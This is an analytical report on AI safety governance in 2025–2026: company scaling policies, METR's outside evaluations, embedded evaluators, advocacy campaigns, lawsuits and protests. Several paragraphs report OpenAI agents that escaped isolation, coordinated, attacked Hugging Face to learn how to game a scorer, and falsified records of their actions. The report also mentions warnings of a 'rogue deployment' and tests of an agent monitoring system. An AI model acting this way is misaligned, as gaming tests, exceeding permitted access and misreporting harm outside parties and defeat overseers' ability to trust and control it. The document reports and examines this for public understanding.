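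The policy changed how Anthropic released a product. In May 2025 the company launched Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, including tighter security and filters to block help with biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Other companies wrote similar policies. METR's *Featured Research* describes an analysis of twelve such policies, which share elements such as capability thresholds and security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Governments deserve part of the credit for the spread of these policies. Britain asked companies for them before its AI summit in 2023, and sixteen companies promised to produce them at the next summit, in Seoul.

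Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relied instead on published plans for safety work and regular reports about risk. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. Anthropic also argued that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, that a company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, and that governments had done less than it had hoped.

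Critics said Anthropic had dropped its promise as soon as keeping it might become expensive. Transformer called the change "the end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR told Time he was worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but the company had competitors in 2023 too. The 2024 version already allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them, so the promise was by then weaker than it looked.

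The less burdensome parts of the policy survived, mainly testing and disclosure. These have some value. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report revealed an internal-only model that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Outsiders would otherwise have had no reliable way to learn of it. Such reports also give evaluators a specific argument to check.

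### How outside evaluators get access

Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, and METR has evaluated DeepSeek's and Qwen's models without their developers' involvement. But it needs a company's invitation to study an unreleased model or internal records. The two sides agree on the questions, dates and material. The evaluator promises confidentiality, and the company checks the draft for secrets before publication.

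METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, though companies give it free access to their models. It is funded by donors, who committed about $71 million between February and August 2026. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies to invite it back. The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

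The redactions have sometimes been minor. Lucas Sato of METR said its public report on OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background about an interim report, and that none of this affected the conclusions. Anthropic went further in 2025, when it gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work (METR 2025). In a later review, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. Readers can learn from such reviews whether an outsider who has seen the redacted evidence thinks it matters.

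Early in 2026 METR ran a larger exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. Each company received a private report. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

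In that exercise METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. It published this in May, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, an outside group, had publicly warned of the right general danger, but its warning did not prevent the incident.

### What the Hugging Face investigators found

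OpenAI let two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, investigate the break-in on its premises. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate while taking a test of hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

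Hugging Face could tell from its own servers that someone had broken in, but not why. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway to help the other agents. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsifications, where an agent made one action look like another, which is worrying for anyone who relies on such records to monitor AI.

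The investigators learned much more because OpenAI let them return. On their first visit, planned for two days, they worked with a few hundred transcripts chosen by OpenAI. They came back twice, for six days in all, and on the last visit received a much larger set, which OpenAI had selected with a simple search for agents that used the message board. They say they significantly revised the report after each return.

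The investigators were also limited to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They could not look into earlier incidents, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and the investigators changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to The Decoder, METR had said in July that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

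The investigators could not question the OpenAI model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said the model was also unavailable to its own researchers. To review so much material in six days, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5%. It tended to accept the agents' own view of what they had done, and the investigators said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

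One reader objected that no other industry would call this an independent report, since OpenAI could remove material and decide whether to invite the investigators back. The reader still thought the investigators had done a great job under the circumstances. The objection is right about who held the power, and a law requiring access would fix much of the problem. But the investigators were not lenient with OpenAI. After the report came out, Cotra wrote in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get".

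Some of this would have come out anyway. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI gave a conference talk and published its own technical report. But without the investigators, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of its agents' reasoning.

### Evaluators with desks at the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar pledge days later.

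Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that evaluators would get access comparable to an employee's so they could observe models during training, but that the details were undecided. Anthropic said it would pay for Accenture's work directly, though in the long run it wanted pooled or government funding.

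On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for evaluators to be independent, with no significant commercial business with the companies they examine and no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture would struggle to meet the first condition, because it also helps Anthropic sell Claude to businesses.

The two companies then negotiated for more control than their public promises implied. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by the Indian Express, cited two people familiar with the talks. They said both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One idea was for company employees to watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said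 it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

The fear of leaks had some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached sensitive information.

By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible, and a week later it announced its terms. Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic offers three levels of access:

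| Level | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings, without approval, after redactions that they can criticise in public |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as the second level |

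METR's six evaluators also work separately from their colleagues. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see the team's work. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or remove its examiners.

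It is hard to say who secured these terms. Anthropic changed its position before Reuters published the story, so the story did not cause that first change. The researchers' letter came earlier and might have helped. Amodei's own words might have helped too, because Anthropic would find it awkward to insist on editorial control after its chief executive had renounced it. The pledges followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents, and years of quiet cooperation with METR had not produced anything like them.

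OpenAI's most concrete step that autumn was a narrower one, letting one METR employee and one Redwood employee spend three weeks testing the system it uses to monitor its own agents. They reported several new vulnerabilities on 22 October. A METR researcher had done the same at Anthropic in March. Asking a company to allow such tests is close to the ideal moderate request, and the results give its engineers a list of things to repair.

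### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's most revealing look inside a company had begun before Amodei's pledge. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes how they interviewed staff and saw results from unreleased models and data on training and computing power.

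METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of that number. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

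The finding depended on access. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had not sped up much. The estimate also surprised METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR said the redactions removed most of the evidence that had been most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. This matters because the conclusions are debatable. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about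 some of the evidence.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This worry is reasonable for anyone who wants AI to slow down, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because the details that would help a competitor are often the ones that would let an outsider challenge the company.

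The report is also an early test of the rewritten scaling policy. Cotra said that, by her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood, along with new safety measures. Two weeks later Anthropic's shares began trading. In its prospectus, the company acknowledged that it would not be safe to let AI systems design their successors without supervision, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*. Engagement had given the public a much better idea of how fast the company was moving, but there was no sign that it had slowed the company.

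### Whether access came with silence

METR has repeatedly published conclusions unfavourable to the companies it works with. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took into account the changes Anthropic planned to make to the report and reached the same verdict.

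Within months of METR's criticism, Anthropic gave the group far more access than before. So an evaluator can criticize a company without losing its access, at least if it is as well known as METR, whose exclusion would attract attention. A newer group with only one client might be more careful about criticizing it.

Former employees have faced stricter terms than METR has. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to agree never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused. After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and released most former employees from them. That July, McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's past severance agreements had also included non-disparagement clauses, and said that signers were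 free to disclose this and to raise safety concerns.

Some evaluators still work under terms that could let an AI company hide an unwelcome finding completely. Reuters saw a contract under which a testing firm may not publish confidential information without the AI company's consent. SecureBio, which has Anthropic's first level of access, needs the company's approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the August risk report. METR can at least complain in public about a redaction, but if Anthropic refused to approve SecureBio's review, outsiders might not be able to tell whether it had been blocked or was only late.

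## What lawful public campaigns have produced

Campaigners can spot a late or missing safety report without inside access. One such case arose at Google in March 2025, and PauseAI's campaign over it asked for far less than a pause.

### Google DeepMind's testing commitments

At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google promised to be open about its models' dangers and to explain what role outsiders played in assessing them. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which developers normally report safety tests. Google published a short card about three weeks later but said nothing about outside testing until after that.

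PauseAI's British branch held a mock trial of the company outside DeepMind's London office that June, in front of a few dozen protesters. In August it published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians. The signatories accused Google of breaking its promise and asked it to publish test results on the day it releases a model and to name the outside testers. They also wanted any version open to the public to count as released, because Google had called the model "experimental".

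Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and confirmed to Time that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after releasing it. It made no new promise, but when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November, it also published a model card and a report on severe risks, and said that the institute and several private firms had tested the new model.

That was most of what the letter had asked for, but Google was also under pressure from others. Journalists had criticised the missing card in April, before the protest. Google had since signed a European code of practice that requires similar documents, and a Californian law due to take effect in January would require a report with each new model. The campaign probably made another late report more embarrassing, but Google might well have improved without it. Meeting the request also took little extra work, since the company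 had already done much of the testing.

### Legislators who sign statements

ControlAI's staff meet individually with British legislators, explain the risk of extinction, and ask them to sign a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By its own account, the group had by May 2025 briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, few of whom knew much about the subject, and by December more than 100 had signed.

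This is real access to politicians, and it may make further signatures much easier to get if, as Fournes argues, politicians avoid taking unusual positions alone. But signing a statement commits a backbencher to very little, and the government decides which bills get time in parliament. Britain still has no law on frontier AI, so ControlAI's effect on what legislators are willing to say is clearer than its effect on policy.

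The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Tens of thousands more people signed within days.

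No frontier AI company stopped work because of the statement. It set no deadline and offered companies nothing for complying, so it was unlikely to affect them directly. It may have made a ban easier for politicians to propose. A year later, the Sanders and Casar bill proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which went further than the statement. But the bill may also have had other causes, since AI agents had attacked a company by then and Sanders had been campaigning against the power of technology billionaires for years.

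### OpenAI's restructuring

The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring more plausibly changed a company's plans. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its non-profit parent give up control of the business in return for shares. That control had allowed the board to briefly remove Altman, and critics saw it as the main legal protection for OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity.

Two groups of critics asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to use their power over charities to stop the plan. A coalition of more than 60 charities, foundations and unions wanted to protect charitable assets. An open letter in April 2025, whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and Hinton, focused more on who would control AGI.

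On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead that October on several conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and owned about 26% of it at the time. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, and a foundation committee can halt a model's release.

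The critics did not get everything they wanted. OpenAI removed the limit on investors' profits, and almost the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation is not much of an outside check on the company.

OpenAI reversed a major plan and named outside pressure as a reason, which companies rarely do. But the pressure that mattered most came from the attorneys general, who could have sued OpenAI and held up investment that depended on the restructuring. Elon Musk was also suing to stop it. The campaigners supplied legal arguments and showed the attorneys general that local charities cared about the outcome, though nobody outside those offices can say how much difference this made.

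Despite the conditions, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety, and he wants it to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

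### California's AI bills

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The groups behind it included the youth organisation Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that regulating frontier AI was the federal government's job. Anthropic asked for amendments and got many of them, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill.

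Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. He asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, that drew on their report. Encode also backed SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it, while OpenAI urged the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Industry associations opposed it.

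| | SB 1047, as vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish an edited copy | Publish one and follow it |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | None |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut a model down | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
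| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but fewer staff qualify |

Supporters of the new bill gave up nearly everything that would have restricted a company's decisions but kept the disclosure requirements. This is roughly what the bargaining models would lead us to expect, since disclosure is the easiest thing for companies to concede. It also gives some support to the view of Soares's friend that a weaker SB 1047 might have passed.

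One advocate of a mass movement drew the opposite lesson from the veto. He argued that SB 1047 was already moderate and the companies fought it anyway, so compromise gains nothing until campaigners have made a pause politically plausible. SB 53 is evidence against this claim. But SB 1047's defeat may have helped SB 53 by making it look modest and putting pressure on Newsom to show that he took the problem seriously. If so, a demand can act as a radical flank for a later, smaller one, even when the same people make both.

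SB 53 has given campaigners legal grounds to challenge AI companies that break their published safety plans. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its plan required. OpenAI denied it. Before SB 53, breaking such a plan would mainly have hurt the company's reputation, but now it can lead to a fine of up to $1 million. The law could still be short-lived, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

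By September 2026 California was again debating outside checks on AI developers, which SB 53 had left out. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, grew out of a proposal by Fathom, whose poll on trust in AI companies appeared earlier. The bill relies on state-approved private bodies to certify that AI developers meet safety standards. The version introduced in 2025 would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over harm. This gave companies a reason to take part, but it would have reduced future victims' protection in court. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers the auditors, with a state register and rules on their conduct.

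The two bills address a weakness in METR's arrangements with the companies, because an evaluator with legal standing would depend less on being invited. But if developers can choose among certifiers, much as Anthropic can choose which evaluators to host, they may look for a lenient one.

### Marches and walkouts

Street protests in 2026 took place in many more cities than before, but most remained small.

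| Date in 2026 | Protest | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | About 300 at the peak, or 500 over the day by Pull the Plug's count |
| 11 July | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Hundreds |
| 17 September | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October | "Freeze AI" walkout, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 14 November | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About 150 |
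| 14 November | Stop the AI Race, Paris | About 100, according to Pause IA, the French branch of PauseAI |
| November | PauseAI's British branch, London | Hundreds |

The July march went from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*). The September rally was on a Thursday morning outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Because the July march was on a Saturday, comparing the two is a poor way to judge whether support had collapsed since July.

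The October walkout is also hard to judge from San Francisco alone. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that activists rallied across 50 American cities and college campuses. No reliable national count exists. If each place had drawn two dozen people, the total would have been about 1,200, which would still be tiny for a campaign whose partners include a national nurses' union. An American advocate complained in 2026 that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a proposed march on Washington against superintelligence, although more people than that work on AI safety.

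According to Enikos, a student at the November rally in San Francisco told reporters that people might hear the movement as a whisper, but that many people whispering together would make a lot of noise.

The marchers have rarely demanded anything that could be granted immediately. In February the London marchers wanted Altman and Amodei to say publicly that they would support a pause if an international treaty backed it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already said something similar, though his answer was only "I think so". By the autumn Altman and Amodei had both spoken in favour of an industry-wide slowdown. In the meantime, their companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which is a likelier reason for their statements than a march of 300 people in King's Cross.

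In November, Stop the AI Race timed its rallies for the week before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen, La Nación reported. One marcher, a former software engineer, said the group sought a treaty because if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. A treaty would address competition better than asking one company to stop. But the marchers' success would then depend on two governments, and a protest outside OpenAI is an indirect way to influence either.

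### Strains within the coalition

The February march in London drew people with different complaints. Transformer reports that one speaker, who had recently won a class action against Apple over its app store, barely mentioned AI. A musician in the crowd wanted a licensing scheme for legitimate uses of AI, not a ban. Frieda Lurken, who co-founded Extinction Rebellion and later Pull the Plug, said there was no need to choose between present harms and future catastrophe.

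One marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone was unsure afterwards whether he should have gone. He is otherwise optimistic about AI, and he heard complaints about monopolies and nuclear power for data centres. He liked the chant "Pause AI" but hated one that told chief executives and "techbros" to get back in the basement. Members of PauseAI's British branch later argued at length over whether to use the word "techbro". The marcher said he might attend another PauseAI protest, but probably not one organised with a group he disliked.

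A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the march was for journalists, politicians and the public more than for people like him. In the volunteer's view, more people had come and the message had lost little. Attendance supports the first claim, but the second depends on what onlookers thought the march was about, and nobody surveyed them.

Local organisers used the "Freeze AI" walkout's single slogan for different demands. In San Francisco, KQED photographed signs calling for water to go to people instead of data centres. In Boston, the head of a teachers' union asked for "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026), while an organiser wanted development frozen until stronger safety measures were in place. In Denver, people rallied outside the state's utilities regulator and called for a statewide moratorium and rules for data centres.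 Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* also describes engineering students who worried about cheating and computing graduates not finding jobs.

A state could satisfy much of the Denver crowd by refusing permits for data centres, and the coalition would then have one less reason to keep meeting.

The walkout's partners also lean left. Irreplaceable lists the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and a group called Schools Drop ICE. Bannon signed the superintelligence statement partly because signatories did not have to agree on anything else. A walkout needs organisations that can bring members out on a weekday, and most of those willing to do so over AI are on the left. This helps explain why it is so hard for a mass movement on AI to stay non-partisan.

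A group's tactics can also affect its partners' reputations. Activists from two of the groups on Irreplaceable's list joined a protest at Anthropic's Manhattan offices on 9 November, where police arrested five people for blocking an entrance. *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, in Tom's Guide, reports that their main fear was a financial crash.

### Asking a court to stop AI development

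On 12 November 2026, three days after those arrests, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, in San Francisco. They sought a court order to stop the companies from developing and releasing new models, which is close to PauseAI's original demand.

The plaintiffs have different reasons for wanting this. The Alliance for Secure AI emphasises catastrophe and AI systems that take over AI research. The Heat Initiative is concerned about children, and its chief executive cited chatbots that had encouraged suicide. The Irreplaceable Education Fund wants the public to have "a say and a stake" in AI's future, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. The fourth plaintiff, Public Citizen, is a long-established consumer group. A lawsuit works better than a march for such a coalition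 because the plaintiffs have to agree on one request and one set of facts.

Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The companies' leaders have said that their products could cause a catastrophe.
2. The companies know that their systems don't reliably do what they intend and that nobody has a dependable way to control them.
3. AI agents have already escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' computers.
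4. Carrying on regardless is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or property of the community at large, and an unfair business practice under Californian law.
5. A court can order a business to stop such a practice.

CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* lists some of the executives' remarks, including Altman's from 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Campaigners had long quoted such warnings, but using them in a lawsuit is more aggressive. It may also discourage frank warnings, because a company's lawyers will advise executives to give fewer of them if they can become evidence against the company.

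The fourth step looks the hardest. A private group that sues under California's unfair competition law normally has to show it lost money or property, and judges may hesitate to halt an entire industry over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. The claims about past break-ins are more conventional, but a court could accept them and order better security instead of a halt. Bonta's suit, filed four days later, avoids the first problem because an attorney general does not have to show a loss of his own. It also targets one company's conduct.

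No court had ordered the companies to stop when these reports appeared, and the lawsuit had no immediate effect on their existing products. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Meta declined to comment and the others did not immediately respond.

States were asking for similar things by then. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October and want to stop it from building self-improving AI unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. These officials first complained about chatbots and teenagers, and later added demands about frontier development. This is some evidence that present harms can lead people to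 act on larger ones.

After Florida's September filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI had a strong reason to pause regardless of the filing, because its own agents had escaped, so the pause may not have been a concession, although the timing makes it look like one.

### Subpoenas and closed doors

The clearest retaliation against lawful critics came in 2025, while OpenAI was fighting Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised the company. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered his while he was having dinner with his wife, and that it demanded his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

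OpenAI said it issued the subpoenas to learn whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. That was a fair question for a defendant to ask, since Encode had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit opposing the restructuring. But Encode denied taking Musk's money, and the messages OpenAI sought about a California safety bill had little to do with the lawsuit. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said his group struggled to buy insurance afterward. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI executive, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

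Encode had made a modest demand, for disclosure rules, and had pursued it lawfully through lobbying and court filings, but it was still subpoenaed. Responding to a subpoena can take a group this small weeks, and donors who fear having to hand over emails may fund less public work instead.

Companies have also fought back through elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others backed a new political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules. Leicht had warned of this kind of reaction, but the industry had also spent heavily against SB 1047, well before the marches grew.

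There is less evidence that companies have cut off groups that previously had access to them. PauseAI had little access to lose, and pressure has sometimes led to talks instead. OpenAI met civic leaders during the fight over its restructuring, and Anthropic eventually supported SB 53, which Encode also backed.

OpenAI's dispute with its critics also did not stop it from working with outside testers. Less than a year after Calvin described his subpoena, the company invited METR and Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face break-in on its premises. It evidently distinguished between groups that lobbied for a law and groups that studied its models. The lobbying may have made the researchers more attractive to OpenAI, but the break-in had given the company an urgent need for credible investigators regardless of any campaign.

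## What blockades, hunger strikes and violence have done to the wider movement

A blockade obstructs a company without hurting anyone, a hunger striker risks only his own health, and an attack such as a petrol bombing endangers other people. Executives and legislators may react quite differently to each, so the effect on moderates may differ too, even though all three can appear in the same news story about opponents of AI.

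### Why Stop AI's founders left PauseAI

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI. According to Morgan (2026), they bonded over civil disobedience, which PauseAI does not allow, and left to start Stop AI. But Elmore told Fortune, "I kicked them out" (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

PauseAI's leaders gave different reasons for avoiding disruption. Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* excerpts a Wired report from May 2024 in which Elmore said she wanted to be "the moderate base" for other organisations and wanted PauseAI to be very trustworthy. Meindertsma, the founder, said that more disruptive action was not justified at the moment. Unlike Elmore's reason, which mostly rules out blockades, his leaves room for one later. Someone who expected AGI within two years could have accepted his standard and still joined a blockade.

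Stop AI later quarreled with people who share many of its fears. Besides the outburst at the effective altruism conference, Transformer mentions a protester who shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio in April 2025 and criticism of Yudkowsky on social media.

### Blockades and occupations

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down outside. Employees called the police, who said the protesters could continue from the public pavement a few feet away, according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*. The protesters refused, and officers cut the chain. Moving would have let them keep their signs and most of their audience, but they would have given up the obstruction and the court case that later brought them far more attention.

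That case drew public attention before it went to trial. In November 2025, someone from the public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman and served him with a subpoena to appear in court. Stop AI announced that, for the first time in history, a jury of ordinary people would consider the threat of extinction.

Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. She argued necessity, the defence that a person broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for her. The jury rejected the defence, as NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* reports, and convicted her of four misdemeanours. The judge dismissed one of them, interfering with a business, on free-speech grounds.

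The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, starting on 14 August 2026. The judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off through 128 hours of community service, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans", but it is weak evidence of what the jurors thought about AI. A necessity defence usually fails if the defendant had a lawful alternative, and the police had offered her one that day, so the jurors could have convicted her even if they found Russell entirely convincing.

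Four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police ended the occupation after two hours and arrested 13 people for unlawful entry. The Sunrise Movement and an anti-AI group called QuitGPT organised it as part of a campaign telling politicians to "Dump Big Tech". Signs accused OpenAI of buying senators, and one organiser spoke of jobs, drinking water and elections. OpenAI could have answered most of these complaints without changing how it trains a model, so the occupation put little direct pressure on the company to do what METR or PauseAI wants.

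Pull the Plug's disruptions in London were smaller. Hotel staff or guests wrestled its members out of the dinner where they had unfurled their banner against Nvidia. In September 2026 another member stood on a chair at a packed AI conference and said that, at best, the men in charge of the technology were "completely incompetent". Formosa Deportiva reports that her speech received 153,000 likes on Instagram and that the Washington Post picked it up. No AI march had drawn nearly that many people, but a like takes almost no effort, and many of those who liked the speech may never have learned that Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies.

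In November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Stop AI members sang outside the company's headquarters, according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026). More than 100 people protested there on 19 November, the day trading began, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Most had left by the time police arrested four people for blocking the doors. KTVU reported that officers acted at the building owner's request and gave the four citations.

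Pho (2026) reports in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that one of the four was Reichstadter. He co-founded Stop AI, but the group says it removed him in 2025, and Morgan writes that he left that August amid internal disputes. A reader who saw his photograph captioned "co-founder of Stop AI" would naturally assume that he spoke for the group, but it is not clear that he did.

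### Hunger strikes

| Who and where | How long | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
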